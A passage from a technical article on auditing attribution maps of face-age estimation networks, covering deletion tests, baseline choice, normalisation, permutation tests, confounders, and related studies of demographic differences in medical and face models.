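With the black fill, Grad-CAM seemed hardly better than chance. The scans and maps were the same in every row, so the fill alone accounts for the difference. The network was correct on only 57% of the scans, so the results may not carry over to better networks. By contrast, Elisha and colleagues found consistent trends with black, blurred and noisy fills on everyday photographs. An auditor should use at least two fills and distrust a result that appears with only one.

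Skipping patches works only for transformers. For other networks, the auditor can fill the gap with the same region of an average face, which keeps the picture closer to a real one. However, the average face has an apparent age. If it looks 35, inserting its eyes will tend to lower the estimate for a 70-year-old and raise it for a child. Letzgus and colleagues' score deals with this by drawing replacements from examples at the reference value. For a reference age of 40, the replacements would come from faces that the network estimates to be 40.

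*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises two other remedies. One, ROAR, removes the highlighted regions from the images and retrains the network so that it can adapt to the gaps. For an age network, the auditor would compare the rise in MAE with the rise after removing random regions. Poolpol and colleagues note that several mapping methods did little better than random in this test. But the retrained network is not the one under audit, and it may learn to use parts of the face that the original ignored.

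The location of the removed pixels can also reveal a person's age. If a method highlights foreheads in old faces and eyes in young ones, a retrained network could learn that a covered forehead means an old person. The ROAD paper identified this kind of leak and replaced retraining with a fill estimated from the surrounding pixels plus a little noise. On a face, this fill would replace an eye with something like smooth skin, which could itself look young.

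*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses an image-generating model to fill in the removed parts of an image. This produces more natural pictures, but generated features such as eyes have an apparent age, sex and ethnicity, and realistic edits still need to be checked.

### The eyes and mouth in XpertAI

In the XpertAI test described earlier, Letzgus and colleagues pasted an average face's eyes or mouth onto old faces. The average eyes lowered the age estimates, while the average mouth raised many of them. This is one of the few deletion tests on an age regressor that check whether a change raises or lowers the estimate.

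The result for the eyes is only moderate evidence. The average face looked younger than these people, so pasting in almost any part of it might have lowered their estimates. The researchers did not report a control with random patches. The mouth result is more convincing because many estimates rose, which the average face's younger look can't explain.

The test doesn't show which aspect of the mouth affected the network's age estimates. The researchers noticed that the map for the age range above 77 concentrated on the lips and teeth. An average mouth blended from many smiling people might produce a higher estimate than a closed one, since smiling tends to raise age estimates. Repeating the test with an average of neutral mouths would help settle this. The test also used only one network and a group of old faces, so it can't show whether mouths have the same effect in other networks or at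 other ages.

### Agreement between methods

An auditor might compare several methods, hoping they will confirm one another. The auditor computes a map of each face with each method, adds up the attributions in each region, and compares the resulting rankings. It seems reassuring if every method ranks the eyes first.

Some methods produce similar maps because they do nearly the same calculation. In some networks LRP gives the same result as gradient times input, and Adebayo and colleagues note that DeepLIFT can too. When they do, agreement between the three counts as only one piece of evidence. Methods that multiply by the input also copy the photograph into their maps, so their maps can show the same edges whatever the network has learned.

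The randomised network gives a baseline for agreement between methods. If maps from two methods have a rank correlation of 0.6 on the trained network and 0.55 on the randomised one, nearly all the agreement comes from the photograph or the network design. Agreement between an occlusion map and a gradient-based map is more informative, because the two methods can go wrong in different ways.

Two methods can disagree without either being faulty. Gradients and Integrated Gradients gave different scores to the age spots in the toy example, and both were right, because they measure different things. Even deletion tests may not settle which map to prefer. Poolpol and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and an attention-based method had about equally good deletion scores, although their maps of scans without lesions looked noticeably different. In malignant scans, most of the maps designed to explain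 a particular class highlighted the lesion, but their deletion scores differed substantially.

People also disagree about what faithfulness requires. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) contrasts the view that the network's internal calculation must run through the explanation with the view that removing the highlighted evidence must lower the score. It argues that the exact claim to test must depend on what the explanation is for. An auditor investigating a gap in errors usually needs to know how the predicted age would change if a feature were different. A deletion test addresses that question more directly than agreement between maps does.

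### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods can't be used reliably to answer this kind of question. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which is based on Shapley values.

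The problem can be shown with two networks that estimate age from a single input, a wrinkle score e. Both return 25 years for the baseline, e = 0, and 61 years for a person with e = 0.9. Any method that satisfies completeness must therefore attribute 36 years to wrinkles in both networks.

- Network A rises steadily by 40 years per unit, so slightly more wrinkles would raise the estimate.
- Network B rises to 65 years at e = 0.8 and then falls by 40 years per unit, so slightly more wrinkles would lower the estimate.

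Nobody could tell the networks apart from the attribution of 36 years. The gradients, +40 and −40, distinguish them immediately.

The general theorem makes two main assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the auditor is asking about, as a black image normally does. The possible networks must also be varied enough to combine any given behaviour near the photograph with a simple bent line elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Then, for any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling,

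specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of reporting a fall in the estimate when it falls, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not reporting a fall when the estimate rises. A rule with a sensitivity of 90% can have a specificity of at most 10%, which guessing without the map can match.

These guarantees have to hold for every network in the class, including strange ones that training might never produce, so the theorem doesn't show whether attributions are informative about typical trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on ten trained networks for each of eight datasets. On the three image datasets, Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to chance at predicting whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that pixel. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple formula to the network's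 outputs near the image, did no better on images, although they sometimes did much better on tables of data. The image experiments tested only single pixels, whose effects are tiny. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, but the experiments don't show how often attributions are misleading about a whole eye or mouth.

Despite the theorem, gradients still correctly describe the effect of sufficiently small changes, and attributions are still reliable for linear models such as the original toy regressor. Integrated Gradients still satisfies completeness, so its attributions add up exactly to the difference between the estimate and the baseline's estimate. But the auditor can't assume that an attribution of 36 years to wrinkles means removing some wrinkles would lower the estimate.

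Running the network repeatedly on changed inputs also still works. Suppose the output changes by at most L years per unit of a feature, the auditor is interested in changes of up to δ units, and the smallest effect worth finding is ε years. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that n runs with randomly chosen values can detect such an effect without false alarms, with a sensitivity of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

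With L = 40, δ = 0.5 and ε = 1, 22 runs give a sensitivity of 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In one of the researchers' examples, detecting a small effect of ten pixels with over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs.

An auditor can keep the number of model runs manageable by testing regions instead of pixels. Covering each of 20 regions with 10 different fills takes 200 runs per face, or two million for 10,000 faces. That is fewer than the three million gradient calculations Integrated Gradients can need for the same number of faces.

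## Comparing maps between groups

Once a mapping method has passed these checks, the auditor can compare its maps between demographic groups. The auditor aligns the maps, puts them on a common scale, adds up the values in each facial region, averages these totals within each group, and tests whether the groups differ by more than chance. Each step discards information, some of which could change the audit's conclusion.

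### Alignment and scale

Ordinary aligned crops put everyone's eyes in about the same place, and the point-by-point matching used by John and colleagues also lines up jaws and foreheads. Both methods remove some differences in face shape. If a network estimates age partly from jaw length, a map on a standard face may show that the jaw mattered, but not that one group had longer jaws.

Many researchers divide each saliency map by its own total, so that the values sum to one and each region has a share. Suppose a network's gradients around the eyes, around the mouth and elsewhere add up to 6, 4 and 10 for a typical face in one group, and to 12, 8 and 20 in another. The shares are 30%, 20% and 50% in both groups, so they don't show that the network is twice as sensitive to small changes in the second group's faces.

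Shares can also suggest differences where there are none. If the mouth's value doubles from 4 to 8 and the other values stay the same, the total rises from 20 to 24. The eyes' share then falls from 30% to 25%, even though the network's response to the eyes hasn't changed.

Dividing each map by its highest value causes a similar problem. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, a 2024 paper, recommends dividing all the maps by one shared number and suggests the 99th percentile of all their values, which a few extreme pixels barely affect. This keeps differences in strength visible, but a few faces with strong maps can dominate an average. Suppose nine faces each have a map that totals 10, with 30% around the eyes, and a tenth has a map that totals 100, with 80% around the eyes. The eyes hold 56% of the combined total, but the average of the ten shares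 is 35%. An auditor should report both the shares and the unscaled totals.

Dividing a map by its total doesn't give meaningful shares when the map has both positive and negative values. If wrinkles add 10 years to the predicted age and smooth cheeks subtract 8, the total is 2, and the shares are 500% and −400%. The auditor can instead normalise the absolute values, which discards the direction of each effect, or treat the positive and negative parts as two separate maps.

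### Adding up regions

Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *FaceX*, divide each photograph into 19 regions, including hair, skin, nose, lips, glasses and background. For each region, they add up the map's values and divide by the number of pixels:

score of region r = (sum of the map's values in r) / (number of pixels in r)

They then average the scores over only the faces in which the region is visible. This keeps people without earrings from lowering the score for earrings, but it also hides how many people wear them. If a network responds strongly to glasses and one group wears them three times as often as another, the two groups could have identical scores for glasses even though glasses change their average predicted ages by very different amounts.

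Dividing each region's saliency by its number of pixels can change the ranking of regions. If the cheeks fill 30% of the crop and have 30% of the saliency, while the eyes fill 5% and have 15%, the cheeks have the larger share but the eyes have three times as much saliency per pixel. Both figures are useful as long as the auditor doesn't confuse them.

Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, measured how much of each Grad-CAM map fell inside the lungs when a network classified chest X-rays for pneumonia. For each sex, the test set had 250 images labelled as showing pneumonia and 250 labelled as not showing it. On average, 64.7% of the map fell inside the lungs for men and 60.8% for women, a difference of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.4). But they did not divide these shares by lung area. If men's lungs fill more of the image,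 even a uniform map would put a larger share inside them. Haupt and colleagues describe the difference as a reason for further tests, not as evidence that the network used the wrong features for women.

Regional totals also don't show what the network responded to within a region. Sarridis and colleagues point out that a high score for hair doesn't show whether hair colour mattered, so they also display the image patches with the highest values. In signed maps, positive and negative values within a region can also cancel out.

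### Averages and individual faces

A group's average saliency may not be typical of the faces in it. If the eyes account for 60% of the saliency in half of a group's faces and 20% in the other half, the average is 40%, the same as in a group where every face has 40%. *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models* (2022) warns that activation maps averaged over large samples look almost identical, even when the samples come from different demographic groups. Auditors should therefore report the spread of regional scores as well as their mean.

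A group's average map also depends on which faces are included. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) averages Grad-CAM maps over the 64 highest-scoring faces in each age and gender group. This average describes the faces that produce a given output most strongly, and those faces may be unlike the rest of the group. An audit of age errors should include ordinary faces and faces with large errors.

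### Shuffling the group labels

Even two random halves of one group will have slightly different average maps. A permutation test measures how large such differences tend to be. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the faces, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the proportion of all these differences, including the original, that are at least as large as the original.

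If the 20 regions were independent and the auditor tested each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) describes a standard solution from brain imaging, where researchers test many thousands of locations. After each shuffle of the group labels, the software records only the largest difference in any region. The auditor then compares every observed difference with this list of maxima.

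For example, suppose the difference for the eyes is 2.5 standard errors. The eyes show a difference at least that large in 120 of 10,000 shuffles, which gives a p-value of 0.012. But at least one of the 20 regions does so in 1,800 of the shuffles, so the corrected p-value is 0.18. This correction accounts for correlations between regions.

The differences should be measured in standard errors. Otherwise, most of the maxima would come from the region with the most variable scores, perhaps the hair, and real differences elsewhere would be hard to detect. Winkler and colleagues also recommend estimating the variance separately for each group when the groups differ in variance, particularly if they also differ in size.

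Photographs of the same person are not independent. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) used a version of the MORPH mugshot collection with 127,319 photographs of about 26,400 people, almost five each. An auditor who shuffled the labels of individual photographs would treat these as 127,319 separate people and could get p-values that are much too small. Averaging each person's maps before the test avoids this.

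With tens of thousands of faces, a difference of half a percentage point may be statistically significant, so a small p-value doesn't mean that the difference is large. It also doesn't show what caused the difference, which may be something other than race or gender.

### A gap caused by age

Suppose the eyes hold 30% of the saliency in faces under 40 and 50% in older faces. This is true in both group A and group B, so the network treats people of the same age alike. But 80% of group A is under 40, compared with 40% of group B. The group averages are:

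- group A: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%
- group B: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 50% = 42%

An auditor who saw only the group-mean maps would conclude that the network relies more on the eyes in group B. An ordinary permutation test would support that conclusion if the groups were large enough, because the averages do differ.

Stratifying by age removes the gap. In both groups, the eyes account for 30% of the saliency for people under 40 and 50% for people aged 40 and over. To get one figure per group, the auditor can weight both groups to the same mix of ages. If 60% of all the faces are under 40, each group's adjusted average is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%.

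Matching gives the same answer by discarding faces. From the 100 people in each group, the auditor can keep 40 people under age 40 and 20 older people. The eyes then account for an average of 36.7% of the saliency in both groups. Matching is easy to explain, but here it uses only 60 people per group, and the result describes the matched sample rather than either original group.

Comparing groups within wide age bands may not fully remove the effect of age. If most of group A's under-40s are teenagers and most of group B's are in their thirties, the groups' maps could still differ because of age. Narrower bands help, as long as each contains enough people.

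The permutation test must also account for the age bands, so the auditor should shuffle labels only among people in the same band. Winkler and colleagues give almost the same example: if a researcher tests for a sex difference while age also affects the images, men and women of different ages are not interchangeable. Very small bands contribute little because their labels can be arranged in few ways. A band with three people from each group, for example, allows only 20 arrangements.

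Regression is an alternative to age bands. Winkler and colleagues recommend a procedure in which the software predicts each region's score from age alone, shuffles what is left over, adds the predicted part back, and tests the group difference again. This uses every face, but it depends on describing the effect of age correctly. For example, a straight line would fit poorly if the eyes' share rose only after 40.

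### Other confounders

Age is only one of the confounders an auditor should check:

- **Pose.** Turning the head hides part of the face and distorts the aligned crop, so a group with more turned heads may have weaker scores on one side.
- **Lighting.** Shadows can hide wrinkles or create lines that resemble them.
- **Hair.** A fringe covers the forehead, and a beard covers the jaw, so the network has to use what remains visible.
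- **Image quality.** Blur removes fine skin texture and may leave the network more dependent on the outline of the face.
- **Predicted age.** With methods that satisfy completeness, older-looking faces tend to have larger totals.

Lighting can considerably affect demographic comparisons. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) compared face recognition scores for pairs of photographs of the same woman. Choosing pairs so that African American and white women had similar median facial brightness reduced the gap between the groups' scores by up to 46.8%, and matching the whole distribution of brightness reduced it by up to 57.6%. Although they studied recognition, an auditor could select photographs for an age comparison in the same way.

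Matching on predicted age is riskier than matching on true age, because the prediction is the network's own output. If the network overestimates everyone in group B by five years, matching on predicted age pairs a 45-year-old in group B with a 50-year-old in group A. This can hide the error the auditor wants to explain. The auditor can match on true age for the main comparison and check whether matching on predicted age gives a different result.

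### Skin brightness and the baseline

Skin tone can change an attribution map even if the network is equally sensitive to light and dark skin. Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline and an average gradient of 2, a skin pixel with a brightness of 0.8 gets an attribution of 1.6, while one with a brightness of 0.3 gets 0.6.

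Brightness differs substantially between groups in real photographs. Wu and colleagues measured the skin on the upper part of the face in MORPH mugshots, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows and nose. On a scale from 0 to 255, the average brightness was 138.7 for African American men and 188.3 for white men. With equal gradients and a black baseline, the white men's skin would get attributions about 36% larger. Wu and colleagues also found that photographs of African Americans were more often underexposed and those of white people more often overexposed, so these averages reflect exposure as well as skin tone.

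Normalising the maps doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a face consists of equal numbers of skin and eye pixels, the eye pixels have a brightness of 0.2, and every gradient is 2. The table shows the eyes' share of the absolute attributions for different baselines.

| Baseline | Light skin (0.8) | Dark skin (0.3) | Eyes' share, light skin | Eyes' share, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | +1.6 | +0.6 | 20% | 40% |
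| Grey (0.5) | +0.6 | −0.4 | 50% | 60% |
| White (1) | −0.4 | −1.4 | 80% | 53% |
| None (plain gradient) | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |

The network is the same in every row, but the baseline changes which group's eyes it seems to rely on more. With a black baseline, it seems to rely twice as much on the eyes of people with dark skin as on those of people with light skin, while with a white baseline it seems to rely more on the eyes of people with light skin.

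The attributions are arithmetically correct. In this simple network, raising a pixel from black to 0.8 adds more to the output than raising it to 0.3. But the auditor wants to know whether the network treats the groups' faces differently, and can't learn that from a comparison with a black picture.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that Integrated Gradients cannot highlight pixels of the same colour as the baseline, whatever that colour is. For this reason, *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejected a black baseline for skin cancer images. Melanomas are often dark, so with a black baseline the lesion would receive almost no importance.

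Other baselines also have drawbacks. A blurred copy of the photograph has nearly the same brightness as the original, which reduces the skin-tone problem, but it shifts attribution towards fine detail. Smooth cheeks would get little attribution even if the network used their smoothness as a sign of youth. Random noise can match some pixels by chance, so the software has to average over many noisy baselines.

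Expected gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients, averages attributions over baselines drawn from the training photographs. If most of those photographs show light-skinned people, dark skin will still get attributions of larger magnitude because it differs more from the average baseline. For example, if the average baseline brightness is 0.7 and the gradient is 2 throughout, a light-skin pixel with brightness 0.8 gets +0.2, while a dark-skin pixel with brightness 0.3 gets −0.8.

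The choice of baseline also affects how well a map performs in tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 everyday photographs. The method scored 0.156 on a faithfulness measure with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

A better baseline for comparing groups would be a realistic face of the chosen reference age, with skin brightness and lighting similar to the original's. This adapts the recommendation in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) that baselines for medical images look realistic and stay close to the original image but lack signs of the disease. The auditor should also repeat the comparison with plain gradients and at least one other baseline. If a group difference changes direction, as it does in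 the table, it reflects the choice of baseline more than the network's behavior.

### A consistency score for eye screening

Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, compared maps between ethnic groups for a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. They used 90,595 photographs of the back of the eye to train and test the network, and made maps with two relatives of Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and SmoothGradCAM++. They normalised each map to sum to one, averaged the maps within each of five groups, and calculated an Explanation Consistency Score (ECS) for each pair of groups:

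ECS(A, B) = 1 − JS(μ_A, μ_B)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the group-mean maps and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ), where M = (P + Q)/2

Identical maps score 1, and maps with no overlap score 0.

The network detected 77% of cases among patients of Indian origin but only 54% among Caucasian patients. The maps differed less between groups. Each group's average ECS with the other four was 0.89 to 0.92 for Score-CAM and 0.85 to 0.88 for SmoothGradCAM++. Djoumessi and Berens found no statistically significant relationship between a group's average ECS and the network's performance on it, although five groups are too few to rule out a relationship.

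Because sicker eyes may produce different maps, they also compared patients with the same grade of disease and averaged the results:

conditional ECS(A, B) = (1/|Y|) Σ_y ECS(A, B among patients with grade y)

Y is the set of disease grades, here the two mildest. With Score-CAM, the groups' scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.87 for grade 1 and from 0.87 to 0.90 for grade 2. An auditor of an age network could use age bands instead of disease grades.

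The study is a useful model because it measures how similar the maps are and controls for an obvious confounder, but its scores are hard to interpret. In the invented age example, with the face divided into eyes and everything else, averages of 34% and 42% give an ECS of 0.995. Even the larger gap between younger and older faces, 30% against 50%, gives 0.97. Two groups can therefore score close to 1 and still differ in a way an auditor would care about, and a score of 0.9 may not be high.

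Djoumessi and Berens don't report scores for shuffled ethnic labels, which would show what to expect from random groups of the same sizes. This comparison matters because averages of fewer maps contain more noise, which lowers the score. Asian patients had the lowest scores in both disease grades, and their group also had the fewest images with disease, only 660 before the data were split for training and testing.

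Individual maps also varied much more than the group averages. The similarity between a single Score-CAM map and its own group's average was only 0.53 to 0.57. The study included only correctly classified images, so it can't show whether the maps differ when the network makes mistakes. An age audit should include faces with large errors, since those are the predictions that need explaining.

### Chance and case mix in mammography

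Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts*, tested whether saliency maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts, where tissue that appears white on an X-ray can hide a tumour. Comparing maps by breast density raises the same problems as comparing them between demographic groups. Jaheen used 1,345 X-ray views with cancer from 751 patients, three convolutional networks, and three mapping methods (Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion).

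The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on or near the cancer in 44% of dense-breast views and 58% of other views. Random placement couldn't explain this gap, because a randomly placed peak would have landed on or near the cancer slightly more often in dense breasts.

Jaheen also compared the saliency per pixel inside the cancer with that in the rest of the breast. If the cancer fills a fraction a of the breast and holds a share s of the saliency, the score is essentially

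lift = log₂{[s/a] / [(1 − s)/(1 − a)]}

A uniform map scores 0 bits whatever the size of the cancer, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. The same formula works for faces. If the eyes hold 30% of the saliency in each of two faces but fill 10% of one crop and 15% of the other, their lifts are 1.95 and 1.28 bits.

The mix of cancers also differed between dense and non-dense breasts. Calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks) made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in non-dense breasts, and the maps located them less accurately than solid lumps. Jaheen used regression to adjust for lesion type and other differences between the groups, such as lesion size and breast size.

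| Mapping method | Gap before adjustment (bits) | Gap after adjustment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 |

A negative gap means the maps were worse in dense breasts. Only the occlusion gap remained statistically significant after correction for testing three methods (p = 0.040), and it came mainly from one of the three networks. When Jaheen let the effects of case mix differ between mapping methods, all three gaps were around −0.2 bits and none was significant.

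A non-significant gap could mean there was too little data, so Jaheen also tested whether each gap was small enough to ignore, defined as less than 0.5 bits in either direction. In the main analysis, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients passed this test. An age auditor who wants to report that two groups' maps are alike needs a similar limit, preferably chosen before seeing the results.

Adjustment can also remove part of a real effect. Dense tissue may hide lumps more than it hides calcifications, so density could influence which cancers doctors find. Jaheen therefore repeated the Grad-CAM analysis, adjusting only for factors that density could not have caused, and the gap was −0.51 bits instead of −0.15. Similarly, adjusting for make-up shows whether the maps differ between men and women with similar make-up, but it removes any difference that make-up itself produces. An audit should report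 the gap with and without this adjustment.

Jaheen used further controls to separate the effect of the image from that of the network. A simple filter that marks small bright spots, without using any network, scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the cancers there were harder to see. The gaps for the trained networks were larger, though after correction for multiple tests the excess was clear only for occlusion. The gaps disappeared when Jaheen randomised the weights, a test run for Grad-CAM and for Integrated Gradients on one network. Covering the cancer also changed the networks' scores less in dense breasts, which suggests they relied on it less.

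An auditor of an age network can run the same controls with an edge detector and a randomised age network. If the edge maps differ between groups as much as the saliency maps do, the photographs alone may explain the difference. But the auditor has no equivalent of the radiologist's outline of the cancer, because nobody knows which part of a face an age network ought to use. The auditor therefore can't show that one group's maps are worse by this standard, only that the two groups' maps differ.

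## What group comparisons of face models have found

No published study appears to compare gradient maps of an age regressor between races and genders. The closest is the study of DEX-like networks described earlier, which grouped its maps by race and gender but chose only one face for each age group. *Age Estimation from Lateral Cephalograms Using Deep Learning* compared Grad-CAM maps by sex for age estimation from skull X-rays, but the maps came from separately trained networks (one for males, one for females and one for both), so it did not compare one network's maps of two groups.

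All the evidence below comes from tasks related to age prediction, such as recognising people, reading expressions and classifying gender. For an auditor of an age network, reusing these studies' methods is safer than assuming their findings apply.

### Unequal errors and nearly identical averages

A face recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers. If the similarity between two lists passes a threshold, the system classifies the photographs as showing the same person. A false match occurs when the system matches photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

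*Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models*, by Fu and Damer, tested two of these networks, with 100 and 50 layers, on two datasets. RFW has about 10,000 photographs for each of four ethnic groups. BFW has 20,000 photographs of 800 people, divided equally between the same four groups and two genders. The table gives the 100-layer network's error rates, using one threshold for everyone in each dataset.

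| Group | False matches, RFW | False non-matches, RFW | False matches, BFW | False non-matches, BFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.04% | 5.7% |
| African | 9.0% | 0.2% | 0.18% | 10.9% |
| Asian | 8.0% | 0.4% | 0.36% | 16.0% |
| Indian | 8.1% | 0.3% | 0.21% | 10.5% |

On BFW, the network made fewer errors of both kinds on Caucasian faces. On RFW, African faces had nine times as many false matches as Caucasian faces but fewer false non-matches. This suggests that the network gives pairs of African faces higher similarity scores, whether or not they show the same person. At a stricter threshold, African faces had 1.7% false matches and 0.5% false non-matches, close to the Caucasian rates in the table. Setting a separate threshold for each group would remove most of this gap, although the 0.5% rate is based on only about 15 errors. An auditor could learn all this from the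 error rates, without saliency maps.

Fu and Damer then made a map of every photograph with Score-CAM, a method related to Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients. It weights each channel by the network's output when only the area the channel highlights is visible. The group-mean maps looked nearly the same for all four ethnic groups and for both genders, and so did the distributions of their values. Djoumessi and Berens likewise found fairly similar group maps in eye screening, despite large differences in detection rates.

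Several things could explain why the errors differed so much between groups while the average maps did not. Score-CAM's coarse patches may hide small differences. Each map also describes a single photograph, whereas a false match depends on two, so even a faithful map may not show why the network confused two people. The network may also rely on the same facial regions in every group but be worse at using them to tell people apart in some groups.

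### Variation within groups

Because the averages were so similar, Fu and Damer compared how much the maps varied within each group. For a pixel at position (i, j), with values from N photographs, they calculated the mean and the standard deviation:

āᵢⱼ = (1/N) × Σₖ aᵢⱼᵏ

σᵢⱼ = √[(1/N) × Σₖ (aᵢⱼᵏ − āᵢⱼ)²]

Here aᵢⱼᵏ is the pixel's value in the map of photograph k. They then took the absolute difference between the standard deviations of two groups:

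Dᵢⱼ = |σᵢⱼ(group 1) − σᵢⱼ(group 2)|

Suppose a pixel on the chin has the values 0.4 and 0.6 in two faces from one group, and 0.1 and 0.9 in two faces from another. Both means are 0.5, so the pixel looks the same in the two group-mean maps. The standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.4, so D, the absolute difference between them, is 0.3. D doesn't show which group varied more, but the researchers also plotted each group's variation along the height and width of the face.

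The largest differences in variation between Caucasian faces and the other groups were around the mouth, chin and forehead for African faces, on the cheeks and forehead for Asian faces, and at the nose and outer eye corners for Indian faces. Women and men differed most at the forehead and chin. The ethnic patterns mostly appeared in both networks and both datasets, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. The gender pattern comes from BFW alone because RFW has no gender labels.

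Differences between the photographs could still explain these patterns. Fu and Damer note that pose, expression and lighting make individual maps differ widely. Their datasets have equal numbers of people in each group, but the groups may differ in these respects. A group with more turned heads would probably have more varied maps even if the network treated all groups alike.

Fu and Damer argue that their results are valid because they resemble known differences in anatomy. An earlier study of facial measurements found that the chin and the area below the nose differed most, on average, between African Americans and Caucasians, and that the chin and forehead differed most between men and women. That study had no figures for Asian or Indian people.

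This resemblance only weakly validates the maps. The anatomical study compared average measurements, whereas D compares the spread within groups, and two groups can have different average chins without one varying more than the other. The highlighted regions also cover much of the face, so some overlap was likely. Even complete agreement might only mean that the maps respond to face shape, as an edge detector's output would, and it would not link the chin to any false match. The maps therefore gave the researchers regions to investigate, which the error figures had not, but they did not explain the errors.

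*Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) hid the pixels that a saliency map ranked highest. With 1% of the image hidden, the similarity scores of a VGG-16 recognition network fell by 0.116 for women and 0.080 for men. The drop was larger for women in almost every combination of network and percentage hidden. Either the highlighted features matter more for recognising women, or women's scores fall more whichever pixels are hidden. Hiding random pixels in both groups would help distinguish these explanations.

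Few studies of faces test whether group maps differ by more than chance. *Neural Networks for Classification and Image Generation of Aging in Genetic Syndromes* did so with a permutation test of 100 shuffles, which compared classifiers' average occlusion maps for two age groups of ten photographs each. It took a non-significant result to mean that the important features did not differ with age. With only ten faces per group, however, the test could easily miss a real difference.

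### Older faces in expression recognition

*Bridging the gap in FER*, by Gaya-Morey and colleagues, compared gradient maps, which an auditor of an age regressor might also use. The researchers trained three networks to recognise seven facial expressions in 257,168 photographs, then tested them on children, adults under 60 and people aged 60 or over.

All three networks did much worse on neutral expressions in the oldest group, often misclassifying them as sad or angry. The group-mean maps varied relatively little with age and more with expression, but the maps for neutral, sad and angry faces all highlighted the forehead, the eyes and the corners of the lips. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest that wrinkles in these places cause the errors. If so, a network could rely on the same regions in young and old faces and still make more mistakes on the old ones, because wrinkles change how those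 regions look.

The error figures had already shown which expressions the networks confused. The maps suggested a plausible reason, but the researchers did not test it by removing wrinkles from the photographs.

They then retrained the networks, giving more weight to photographs with rare combinations of age and expression. The best result came from ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, rose from 0.753 to 0.814 for the oldest group. The gap between this group and younger adults fell from 0.092 to 0.038. The changes for individual expressions did not match the changes in the maps very well:

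| Expression | Performance in the oldest group | Change in the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | largest improvement | very little |
| Sadness | improved | more weight on the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth |
| Anger, disgust, fear | slightly worse | very little |

Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude that a shift in the highlighted regions was key to the improvement. The result for sadness supports this, but the improvement was largest for neutral expressions, whose maps hardly changed.

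Differences between photograph collections also confound the comparison between age groups. All the photographs of people aged 60 or over came from one collection, FACES, with 114 photographs per expression, while those of younger adults came from five collections and those of children from four. The researchers used only frontal photographs taken in controlled conditions, but cameras, lighting and instructions to the people photographed could still differ between collections. FACES also includes younger adults, so comparing ages within that collection would have removed much of this problem.

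### Maps that differ because the pictures differ

The group-mean maps in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, by Park and He, look different across groups. They took ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on everyday photographs, and retrained only its last layer to predict whether CelebA's annotators had labelled a face "attractive". They divided the faces by the dataset's "young" and "male" labels, then averaged the Grad-CAM maps of the 64 highest-scoring faces in each group.

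| Group | Main highlighted area | Accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | nose and mouth | 81% | 0.95 |
| Older women | along the nose towards the mouth | 80% | 0.80 |
| Young men | forehead and mouth | 77% | 0.80 |
| Older men | upper forehead | 92% | 0.40 |

The network had its highest accuracy but its lowest average precision on older men. Average precision measures how well the network ranks faces with the "attractive" label above faces without it, and it tends to be lower when the label is rare. If few older men have the label, a network can be right about most of them by always predicting "not attractive".

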